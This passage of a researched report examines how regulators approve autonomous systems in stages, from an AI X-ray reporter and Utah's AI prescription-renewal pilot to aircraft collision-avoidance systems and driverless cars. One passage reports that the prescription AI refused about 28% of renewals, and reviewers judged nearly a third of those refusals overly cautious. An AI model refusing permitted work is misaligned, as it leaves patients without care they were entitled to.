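Such a comparison would be difficult to interpret anyway, because a live tool changes the outcomes that researchers use to score it. If a model predicts sepsis and doctors prevent it, the record shows a false alarm. If surgeons operated because the SickKids model predicted surgery, its predictions would come true and its accuracy would appear to rise. A hospital could avoid both distortions by hiding the output for a random sample of patients and scoring the model on them. It could also compare how patients fared with and without the tool.

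### Reporting only the normal X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval in 2022 to report chest X-rays without a radiologist if it finds nothing abnormal, while radiologists read the rest. This is a sensible first capability because the only dangerous mistake is to call an abnormal image normal. If the system wrongly flags a normal image, a radiologist still reads it.

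Oxipit introduces ChestLink to each hospital in stages. It first audits the hospital's past X-rays to estimate how many ChestLink could report. ChestLink then reports on new X-rays while radiologists check its work, and it reports alone only after that. These stages don't determine what the regulator allows, because the European approval covers autonomous reporting from the outset.

Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested ChestLink on past X-rays of 1,529 patients from Danish hospitals. Expert radiologists judged 1,100 of them abnormal. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the abnormal X-rays, or 99%, whereas the hospitals' original reports had identified about 72%. It recognised 120 of the 429 normal X-rays as normal, so it would have automated about 8% of all the reports.

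Those figures also mean that 10 of the 130 images it classified as normal, or one in 13, were abnormal. Nearly three-quarters of these patients had abnormal X-rays, a much higher share than a family doctor would expect. In a clinic where only a fifth of the X-rays were abnormal, the same error rates would make about one in 120 of the automated reports wrong. A hospital therefore can't use another hospital's results to judge how reliable these reports will be, but it can use the audit of its own images to estimate this before any patient depends on them.

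### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying a similar progression with an AI system that renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets aside certain state rules for a year so that the company Doctronic can operate the system. Doctronic began operating it in January 2026.

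A patient first proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The system checks a national database of prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. The original list had about 190 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions. The system is not allowed to start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

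Supervision loosens in three phases. The table compares Doctronic's agreement with Legion Health's. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes the later Utah pilot, in which Legion Health's chatbot renews some psychiatric drugs.

| Phase | Doctronic, as signed | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it | First 250 patients; no required agreement rate | First 250 requests; more than 98% agreement to advance |
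| A doctor reviews each renewal afterwards | Next 1,000 patients; no required agreement rate | Next 1,000 requests; more than 99% agreement to advance |
| Doctors review a sample | 5–10% each month | Continuing samples, plus audits after incidents |

The state has since changed the rule for Doctronic. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can leave the first phase, and the office must still approve the move. Fortune (2026) had already reported a threshold of 250 per category when the pilot began.

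Counting renewals by drug group is an improvement, because otherwise 250 renewals of common blood-pressure pills could have counted toward looser supervision of anticoagulants. But the groups may still be too broad. Doctronic's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, an anticoagulant that can cause serious bleeding. If the state's groups follow those classes, a record of mostly aspirin renewals could justify looser supervision of apixaban. Even 250 correct renewals of a single drug would show with 95% confidence only that the error rate for that drug is below 1.2%.

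### The results so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, when doctors still reviewed every renewal. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When a reviewer asked for more information instead, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors thought the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The system declined to renew in the other 28%, and reviewers considered 31% of those decisions overly cautious.

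The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because second doctors reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected. Their reviews could raise the rate but not lower it. They overruled about two-thirds of the objections, but might also have objected to some renewals that the first doctors had approved if they had seen them. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and knew what the system had recommended, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

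According to slides the State of Utah showed its medical board, reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, which no system could reach when doctors disagree. But reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree with each other most of the time, so the comparison doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous renewal.

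Doctronic would have failed Legion's first test with either 91% or 97% agreement, because the test requires more than 98% agreement on 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would still have about a 13% chance of passing. It would have almost no chance of passing the second test, which allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests, but during that test its renewals would reach patients before a doctor had seen them.

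Small percentages also matter at the scale Doctronic plans. If 3% of recommended renewals are ones that neither doctor would approve, a system acting alone on 10,000 requests would issue about 216 such renewals. Most might be harmless. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, mentions no reports of serious safety incidents and rates the risk in the disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" or lower. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit to patients.

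### What doctors object to

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the pilot. The board's head, Alan Smith, said in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news. The Utah Department of Commerce declined to suspend it, explaining in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good defence of the first phase, but the board's main worry was that the system would later authorise renewals without enough oversight.

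The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects that prescription renewals are often more complex than they look. A renewal request may be a doctor's chance to notice that a condition is getting worse or that a drug is causing harm.

The state accepts part of this argument. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the prescription database shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, but not laboratory results, blood pressure readings or recent diagnoses. It adds that this information is most useful in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot does. The office still recommended encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their full medical records. A requirement would shut out many people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22% of adults in Utah. Pharmacists and online doctors also often renew prescriptions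 without full records.

The office also argued that full records would add little safety because the drug list already excluded the medicines for which they matter most. But the same memorandum proposed requiring up-to-date laboratory results for several drugs still on the list, including apixaban and the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone, which weakens that argument. It also recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, narrowing the approval in response to criticism before loosening any supervision.

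Responsibility for mistakes has also been disputed. Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and the memorandum proposed deleting the clause. The office now says that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must insure themselves or carry malpractice cover for the AI. It is less clear whether the system also needs federal approval as a medical device. Doctronic regards its work as medical practice, which states regulate. Its executives wouldn't say whether they had sought permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

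*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in JAMA Health Forum, credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards. As TechRepublic summarises it, the analysis also criticises the limited pre-launch evidence and calls for independent evaluation. Doctronic's proposal relied on a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the system's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term prescriptions, so a silent trial on renewal requests that doctors were already handling could have supplied more relevant evidence before any patient used the system.

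Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported in October that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined the programme. Each new task needs its own agreement. One company, Nolla Health, may use AI to diagnose and treat mild acne, a broader task than renewing a prescription but for a much less dangerous condition. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs and, eventually, new prescriptions for low-risk conditions.

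### Changing a device after approval

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that doctors have judged many of its refusals too cautious. Tuning may well improve the system, but each adjustment creates a version that the earlier reviewers never checked, and loosening the renewal criteria is the kind of change most likely to make it approve a renewal that should be refused.

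In the United States, the maker of an authorised medical device must normally submit a new application to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that developers want to retrain often. Congress changed the law in 2022 so that the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

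The FDA's guidance, finalised in 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The maker first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, including the data it will use and the results a new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

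Suppose a company sold a model like the one at SickKids. Its plan might allow retraining on images from a new make of scanner, provided that the new version detected at least 90% of obstructed kidneys in a fresh test set and cleared at least as many unobstructed kidneys as the old version did. If the new version failed, the company would have to keep the old one. Letting the model decide by itself which children need surgery would change its intended use, so the company would have to apply again.

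A predetermined plan therefore lets a maker improve a device at its approved task, but a riskier capability still needs a new decision by the regulator. The plan's tests also have to resemble current practice. If the company tested its new version only on stored JPEGs, the model could meet every target and then fail on a hospital's PNG files. Running each new version silently beside the old one on live scans before release would guard against that.

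## In-service trials of aircraft systems

The American airline Piedmont ran a silent trial on passenger flights almost forty years before the SickKids trial. In November 1981, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a prototype collision-avoidance system for the airline's Boeing 727s, on condition that it only collected data and that the pilots did not use it. The FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS) Third Symposium* (1982) includes a summary of the trial.

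The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends radio signals to the transponders that other aircraft carry for air traffic control, and works out each aircraft's distance and altitude from the replies. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left before a possible collision, which is 30 seconds for two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots. TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which points out the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilot to climb, to descend, not to climb, or not to descend.

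### A warning that the pilots could not see

Piedmont's pilots could not see the display. Observers sat behind them and watched it on about a third of the flights, and a tape recorder stored the data whenever TCAS detected a conflict. TCAS issued 329 traffic advisories and 32 resolution advisories in 928 hours. Aircraft on the ground set off 148 of the traffic advisories and seven of the resolution advisories, and the observers thought this fault had to be fixed.

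That left 25 resolution advisories about aircraft in the air. Analysts judged that eight would definitely have required a change of flight path and ten would not. The other seven depended on what the pilots intended to do, which the recorder couldn't capture. For example, a pilot who is already levelling off doesn't need to change the flight path to obey an instruction not to climb. The analysts estimated that an average airliner would get about one advisory a month that called for a manoeuvre.

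None of the alerts resulted from an air traffic control error, and most of the resolution advisories that observers saw came near airports, in clear weather, when the pilots could already see the other aircraft. The trial therefore provided good evidence about unnecessary alerts but almost none about whether TCAS would prevent a collision. According to the summary, the timing of the alerts would also change once pilots began responding to them, which is an early form of the open-loop problem.

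In response, engineers developed logic to ignore aircraft on the ground and removed a message that told simpler TCAS units whether the airliner intended to pass above or below, because a crew that could see the other aircraft might reasonably do the opposite. Some observers had watched the display all day without seeing an alert, so FAA officials planned to equip 10 to 18 more aircraft to collect experience faster. For the next phase, they expected to let pilots follow an advisory only after seeing the other aircraft and confirming that the manoeuvre made sense.

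### From a hidden display to every airliner

The FAA hoped to start that phase in April 1983, but it didn't begin until March 1987. *Comprehensive Test and Evaluation of the Dalmo Victor TCAS II Industry Prototype* (Rehmann, 1986) describes some of the work in between. Running about 1,100 simulated encounters through the system exposed logic errors that the engineering tests had missed. When 13 pilots flew with a working display, some missed the word "don't" or "limit" in a spoken warning and tried to manoeuvre the wrong way, a mistake that a trial with the display hidden could not have revealed. The engineers then reworded the warnings. In Seattle, the new logic for ignoring parked aircraft failed because of uneven ground near the airport, and analysts had to find a setting that worked there.

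The FAA administrator had promised to "crawl with TCAS, then walk, then jog, then run". The table is based on the Office of Technology Assessment's 1989 report to Congress, *TCAS Development and the Federal Role*, with the hours taken from a later FAA booklet.

| Trial | Dates | What the pilots could do | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piedmont, first phase | November 1981 to March 1982 | Nothing, because the display was hidden | 928 |
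| Piedmont, second phase | March 1987 to January 1988 | Use TCAS in visual conditions only | About 1,200 |
| United | January to July 1988 | Use TCAS in all airline operations | Over 2,000 |
| Northwest | From October 1988 | Use TCAS in all airline operations | About 2,500 |

In the second phase, Piedmont's pilots found TCAS helpful for spotting other aircraft, and it had no noticeable effect on their workload. But alerts were more frequent than expected. *Pilots' Use of a Traffic Alert and Collision-Avoidance System (TCAS II)* (Chappell, Billings and colleagues, 1989) quotes figures for 828 hours of airline flying, apparently from this phase, with a resolution advisory about every 22 hours. In the hidden trial, there had been one every 29 hours, even counting the false alerts from aircraft on the ground.

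These trials total roughly 6,600 hours, far too few to measure an effect on collisions. American airspace had seen only two mid-air collisions involving large airliners in the previous 15 years. By the formula for trials without a failure, 6,600 hours without a collision show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below one in 2,200 hours. The evidence for TCAS as a safeguard came instead from millions of computer simulations and from safety studies, which estimated that it would cut near-collisions by more than 90% but would also cause a few.

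Congress mandated TCAS before the last trials were finished. After an airliner and a private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, it required the system on passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats by the end of 1991, a deadline later extended to the end of 1993. The Office of Technology Assessment wanted airlines to equip 15 to 30% of the fleet early, because nobody could predict how thousands of pilots and controllers would react. It warned in *Implementing TCAS* that airlines' plans could take the equipped share from under 10% to over 80% within a year, leaving little time to find a fault before most of the fleet had it.

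Regular service began in June 1990, and wider use exposed new problems. Flight Safety Foundation (1992) reported that TCAS conflicted with some air traffic control procedures, including those for parallel runways. Before approval, analysts had calculated from radar data that in 90% of cases a pilot would need to climb or descend less than 300 feet to resolve an advisory. In service, pilots often moved much further, which disrupted the controllers' work. According to the FAA's booklet, this discovery was part of the reason for Version 7.0, a major software revision.

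### Why collision alerts suit shadow mode

Each alert has a definite start and content, so analysts can count alerts and examine them individually. When the crew doesn't know about an alert, both aircraft carry on as they would have anyway. Analysts can then use the recorded tracks to see how close the aircraft came and tell whether the alert was needed, unless a pilot or controller had already acted to keep them apart. In this respect, alerts are more like diagnoses than like long interactions, which are hard to evaluate from logs.

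Engineers can also turn recorded tracks into new encounters and run each version of the software through them. Drumm (1996) tested Version 6.04a on about two million simulated encounters derived from real tracks, to check that it had fixed a safety problem without creating others. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes the same kind of test for Version 7.1, with more than eight million encounters, including some in which one pilot ignores the advisory. A steering system is much harder to test this way because its errors can build up over a whole journey, whereas a TCAS encounter lasts less than a minute.

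A replay depends on an assumption about how pilots will respond. The TCAS logic allows them five seconds to start a manoeuvre. In Chappell and colleagues' flight simulator, airline crews took an average of 1.9 seconds and exceeded the limit in only one of 57 cases, but they knew the study was about TCAS. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports that on real flights, pilots were flying at the required vertical speed eight seconds after an advisory in only 38% or 55% of cases, depending on the method of analysis.

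The researchers had told the simulator crews not to manoeuvre based on the traffic display alone, because this could invalidate TCAS's calculations. Seven of the eight crews that had the display did so anyway. Still, crews with TCAS never came dangerously close to another aircraft, by the researchers' definition, in 96 flights, while crews without it did so four times in 32 flights.

The most serious failure by pilots to follow TCAS came in July 2002, when two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after a crew manoeuvred against its advisory. Engineers then changed TCAS so that it could reverse its advisories in more situations during an encounter. Monitoring has continued long after approval. Olszta and Olson, for example, analysed 36,689 resolution advisories from five areas around American airports to find out how many were unnecessary.

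### A system that takes the controls

TCAS leaves the decision to the pilot, but the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can take control of the aircraft. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to the Air Force, it first prompts the pilot to avoid the ground. If the pilot does not respond, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity, then hands back control.

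Fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, so the system has to distinguish deliberate dives from those of a disoriented pilot. A nuisance activation interrupts a pilot who was about to recover anyway. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance activations above recovering the aircraft. Nuisance activations can lead pilots to distrust the system and turn it off. Airlines had already learned this from the ground-proximity warnings that became compulsory in the 1970s. *Implementing TCAS* recounts that early false alarms eroded pilots' confidence. Crashes into the ground still fell sharply, and the later ones happened because pilots had ignored the warning or switched it off.

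Shadow mode could help identify nuisance activations. A silent version of Auto GCAS could record when it would have taken over, and if the pilot then recovered safely, the activation would probably have been a nuisance. But the record couldn't show whether the automatic climb would clear a ridge, or how an unwanted climb would affect a pilot in the middle of an attack. To find out, test pilots had to let the system fly the aircraft. In 1998, a joint American and Swedish team flew more than 350 test manoeuvres, including dives at the ground and at mountainsides. Later tests led to further changes, and the U.S. Air Force's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes adjustments after 2010 to the predicted path, the height margins and the recovery itself, to protect pilots in more situations and reduce nuisance activations.

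The Air Force introduced the system one aircraft type at a time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF to Begin Fielding F-16 Collision Avoidance System* reported that operational testing ended in the summer of 2014. Newer F-16s began to receive the system that September. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives June 2019 as the planned start for the F-35 and 2020 for older F-16s, each after its own flight tests. This was a form of staged certification in which approval of the same capability was extended to new aircraft types, with some new evidence required for each.

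The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious and harder when the pilot was already pulling up. The case for the system doesn't depend on every save being counted correctly, though, since the kind of crash it is designed to prevent had caused about three-quarters of F-16 deaths.

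### Learned control with pilots aboard

Auto GCAS follows rules that engineers wrote, whereas the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force uses for research, has flown under the control of software trained by machine learning. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in 2024 that the aircraft had made 21 such flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and that the programme had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time. In September 2023, the learned software flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacking ones, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch the software off, but did not have to during the dogfights.

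The 21 flights were supervised operation against an opponent who reacted, which shadow mode cannot reproduce. They are much weaker evidence about reliability. Even if all of them had used the same software and none had needed a takeover, the 95% upper confidence limit on the takeover rate would be about 13% of flights. The software changed so often that each version flew far fewer than 21 times. The pilots' restraint is also hard to interpret without knowing how close to danger they would have let the aircraft get before taking over.

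### A simple controller behind a complicated one

Run-time assurance gives part of the safety pilot's job to software. A monitor continually checks whether the aircraft is about to cross a limit, such as a minimum height or a minimum distance from another aircraft. If it is, a backup controller takes over, flies the aircraft back to safety and may then return control. The monitor and the backup must be simple enough for engineers to verify by ordinary methods, and the limits must be set so that the monitor switches to the backup while recovery is still possible. Auto GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system, backs up a human pilot in this way, and the same design can back up a learned controller.

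With a monitor and a backup, the safety argument no longer depends mainly on the learned controller. Suppose the controller approaches a limit on one flight in 100, and the backup fails in one of every 1,000 takeovers. If the two kinds of failure are independent, an accident happens on one flight in 100,000. An authority could accept a mediocre learned controller at that rate. The assumption of independence is the weak point, however, because a faulty altimeter could give wrong readings to both the controller and the monitor.

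With the backup in place, safe flights are poor evidence about the learned controller. The system as a whole would be expected to complete 10,000 flights without an accident, but the backup would have had to take over from the controller about 100 times. If the authority later considered removing the backup or loosening the limits, it would have to examine those takeovers rather than the accident-free record.

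The software leaves a better record than a human supervisor in one respect, because it applies the same rule on every flight and a fall in takeovers can't result from boredom. Engineers can also leave the learned controller running after a takeover and log its commands as shadow decisions, which would show whether the controller had begun to correct itself. But a monitor can enforce only what engineers can express as a limit, such as a minimum altitude of 500 feet. It has no simple way to check whether the aircraft has chosen the right target.

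### What regulators accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts machine-learning applications into three levels. A Level 1 system assists a person. A Level 2 system works in a team with a person and may carry out some actions under that person's oversight. A Level 3 system decides and acts with little or no supervision. EASA published guidance for Level 1 first and extended it to Level 2 in 2024. In November 2025, it published its first draft rules on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, covering Levels 1 and 2, and opened them to comment until February 2026.

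The levels resemble staged certification, but they divide the regulator's work into stages rather than setting out steps for a particular system to advance through. A developer whose product performs well at Level 1 must still make a separate case for Level 2.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan, not a set of rules. It favours an incremental approach that starts with lower-risk uses and applies the experience to riskier ones. It also separates learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. Porter and colleagues make the same distinction when they ask testers to freeze the software.

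Neither the European guidance of 2024 nor the American roadmap specifies how many shadow decisions would justify a wider approval. The European guidance calls for developers to record data in service so that they can keep reassessing safety. These data are more useful for confirming or narrowing an approval than for granting one.

In practice, regulators have gone somewhat further than the documents. The FAA used Piedmont's hidden trial to judge how often alerts would occur and whether they would disrupt a flight, and then let pilots use TCAS under restrictions. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* gave EASA a comparison of TCAS Version 7.1 with the changed logic of its successor, ACAS Xa, in simulated encounters representing about thirty billion flight hours. Both systems advise a pilot who can refuse the advice, so these cases offer little guidance on how much a regulator should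 trust the recorded decisions of software that would fly the aircraft itself.

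## Road vehicles: permits, recorded decisions and crash records

Regulators have let driverless taxis onto public roads in stages. Companies have recorded huge numbers of their vehicles' decisions, but regulators have rarely made formal use of these records when deciding whether a company can move to the next stage.

### California's permit ladder

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants permits in three steps. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and can then apply to run a commercial service. Cars must complete 50,000 miles in each test phase, and heavy trucks 500,000. Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous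 Vehicles* (2026). A robotaxi company must also meet the separate rules of the state's Public Utilities Commission.

According to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a manufacturer seeking a permit must submit a safety case covering at least 14 areas, in addition to completing the required miles. Before allowing a commercial service, the DMV must find that the company has tested enough to show that its system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The rules don't define that phrase, but they allow the DMV to consult outside experts. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, a company must describe how its evidence supports the safety case but doesn't have to submit all of the evidence, which may be highly technical and voluminous.

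A company that has completed the permit stages in one operating domain must repeat them in a new one, testing there with a driver before it tests without one. Covington lists seven kinds of change that require a modified permit, from the level of automation to the days of operation, and each brings more test miles and paperwork. Truck makers may count part of their mileage from other states if the conditions are the same or comparable, which the DMV judges by type of road, speed, climate, signs and similar features. This rule is a rough form of the "no worse than before" premise, but it relies on an official's judgement instead of a stated probability.

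Fifty thousand miles of testing provides little evidence of safety. In the RAND study, human drivers had 190 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, so an average driver has about a 9% chance of having one in 50,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 39% chance of finishing the phase without one. The state's permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, or about 50,000 every two days, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The requirement ensures that a company has some experience, but the rest of the evidence of safety has to come from the safety case.

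Miles in shadow mode don't count towards the total, because the rules require autonomous miles. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January draft of the rules, defines autonomous mode as operation in which the technology performs the driving task. None of the 14 elements the draft lists for a safety case requires shadow decisions, but a company could describe them under validation testing, and the DMV could decide how much weight to give them.

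The new rules also end the reporting of disengagements, which the DMV concluded "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because the reports included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies must instead report failures that stop the system from driving reliably, along with hard braking and cars that get stuck in traffic. The change removes a misleading number but gives companies more discretion over which events to report. If a test driver takes over because the car is heading for the wrong lane, the company must decide whether the system malfunctioned or the driver was just being cautious.

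### Named roads and top speeds

In December 2025, China's industry ministry gave its first two conditional approvals to cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. Each approval covered only named expressways and set a maximum speed. Changan's car could drive itself in traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 kilometres per hour. The car from Arcfox, a brand of the Beijing carmaker BAIC, could drive itself in Beijing at up to 80 kilometres per hour. The companies had to pass product tests and a safety assessment, and designated operators, not private buyers, ran the first cars.

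An approval limited to named roads is easy to enforce, and an assessor can inspect every junction and count the roadworks. But statistics from those roads can't easily justify extending the approval, because each new road needs a separate argument about how closely it resembles them.

The United Nations' first regulation on automated lane-keeping, in force since 2021, covered motorway driving at up to 60 kilometres per hour, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 from January 2023. Under the broader UN rules of June 2026, regulators approve a safety case, which is an argument that the system is safe, whereas California also requires a minimum number of miles. Decisions recorded in shadow mode can support a safety case, but neither the Chinese approvals nor the UN rules specify how many are needed for a wider approval.

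### What Tesla said shadow mode would prove

In October 2016, Tesla announced that all its new cars would carry the hardware for full self-driving. Elon Musk told reporters that the software would run in shadow mode while people drove, recording when it would have acted. With enough of these records, Tesla expected to show regulators that the system was safer than a human driver.

Tesla had described a more modest use a month earlier. It wanted its cars to brake for obstacles detected by radar, but an overhead sign or bridge can look like a stopped vehicle on radar. Each car would therefore record where it would have braked and compare this with what the driver did. If several cars drove safely past the same object, Tesla would add it to a list of objects to ignore. Shadow mode is well suited to exposing false alarms of this kind.

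Musk's larger claim is hard to support because the log is one-sided. When a human driver crashes, engineers can check whether the software would have braked in time, but the log contains no crashes that the software would have caused, because it was never in control. Suppose that people crash 100 times and the software would have avoided 60 of those crashes. That looks like a 60% improvement, but the software might also have caused 200 crashes on trips that the human drivers completed safely. Those would appear in the log only as disagreements between the software and the driver, scattered among millions of harmless ones, and somebody would have to find them and reconstruct what would have happened next.

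Tesla has been clearer about how shadow mode helps it find training examples. At an investor event in 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, described teaching the cars to predict when a vehicle in the next lane is about to cut in. Tesla collected examples from customers' cars, labelled them by what the other vehicle did a moment later, and trained a network on them. It then ran the network in shadow mode, collected the cases the network got wrong, and retrained it before letting it influence the driving. In 2021, Karpathy described a larger project to replace radar with cameras, in which 221 triggers selected clips to save and the team went through seven rounds of shadow mode.

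Training and safety assessment need different records. A trigger saves a clip when something odd happens, so the saved clips are useful for training but can't be used on their own to calculate an error rate. A network that was wrong in 400 of 1,000 saved clips isn't necessarily wrong 40% of the time. An assessor would need a random sample, or at least the number of moments that set off no trigger. Once a team has trained a new network on the clips, it also can't use them to test that network fairly.

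Tesla had perhaps the largest shadow-mode programme in the world, but in a letter to the DMV about its testing in 2017, it reported no autonomous miles on California's roads. Tesla wrote that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were running features in shadow mode, and acknowledged that these cars weren't in autonomous mode as the state defined it.

The safety reports that Tesla began publishing in 2018 give the miles driven per crash with the company's driver-assistance software switched on. This figure measures the software and the driver supervising it together, mostly on easier roads, and is not the comparison that Musk described. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted for the heavier use of Tesla's Autopilot on freeways, and its advantage shrank from 43% to 10%.

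Tesla released its more ambitious software, Full Self-Driving, in stages, with drivers supervising it. It gave the software to a small group of customers in October 2020, then to drivers rated as careful using data from their cars, and in late 2022 to any North American customer who had paid for it. Choosing careful drivers was a sensible way to limit risk, but it meant the early record came from unusually good supervisors. In early 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars to change how the software behaved at junctions, after federal regulators raised concerns.

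Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. When the service opened, Texas had no staged permits with mileage requirements. In California, Tesla had no driverless permit by early 2026 and kept a person in the driver's seat.

### Replaying the takeovers

Waymo has published a kind of evidence that Tesla has not. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* covers 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel, and 65,000 miles in 2019 and 2020 without an operator. The researchers wanted to know how many collisions the operators had prevented.

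For each takeover, they gave the driving software the recorded sensor data and the car's position and motion just before the operator stepped in, then simulated what the car would have done over the next few seconds. If the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of another road user, a second simulation let that road user react. The second simulation matters when, for example, the car starts to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross and the operator overrides it. The driver behind didn't have to brake in the recording, so the first simulation could show a collision that any attentive driver would have avoided.

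More than 99.9% of takeovers would have led to no contact. But the operators had prevented 27 contacts, and adding these to the 20 that had actually happened brought the total to 47. It also raised the number of events violent enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle from three to eight. The researchers expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries, and nearly all involved a mistake by another road user.

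The driverless miles provide a small check on the replay method. The supervised cars had 46 real or simulated contacts in 6.1 million miles. At that rate, about half a contact would be expected in the 65,000 driverless miles, and there was one. That is consistent with the replay, but zero or two contacts would have been too.

Some of the results depend heavily on how the researchers modelled other people. In one event, a car drove the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. The simulated Waymo stopped, and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour because the researchers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. An alert driver might have avoided the crash. For simplicity, the models gave one fixed response to each situation, although the researchers acknowledge that people could respond in a range of ways. The models are also proprietary, so outsiders can't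 try other assumptions.

The replay was more trustworthy because the researchers ran the software version that had been in the car at the time, not the latest one. Engineers had used those same takeovers to improve the later software, so a replay with the latest version would have overstated its performance.

Waymo doesn't treat the replay as sufficient by itself. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company says that neither simulation nor real driving alone can justify a confident decision to deploy. It checks its simulator on closed tracks, for instance by confirming that a hard stop in simulation matches one by the real car. The replay also leaves out any danger the operators missed, because it starts from takeovers.

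### An 82% reduction, and compared with whom

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles, driven up to the end of June, and found that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that the company claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes. These figures are based on real outcomes with no supervisor in the car, so they avoid most of the problems that affect shadow decisions and takeovers.

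Waymo's researchers described the method in a 2025 paper that covered the first 56.7 million miles. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the federal government. For human drivers, they used police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same cities, giving more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. They excluded freeways. They also raised the human crash figures to account for crashes not reported to the police, using a federal estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

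Waymo would keep most of its advantage without that last correction, which is open to suspicion because it raises the human crash rate. If the 2026 analysis used the same correction, removing it would cut the human rate by about a third and lower Waymo's advantage from 82% to roughly 73%.

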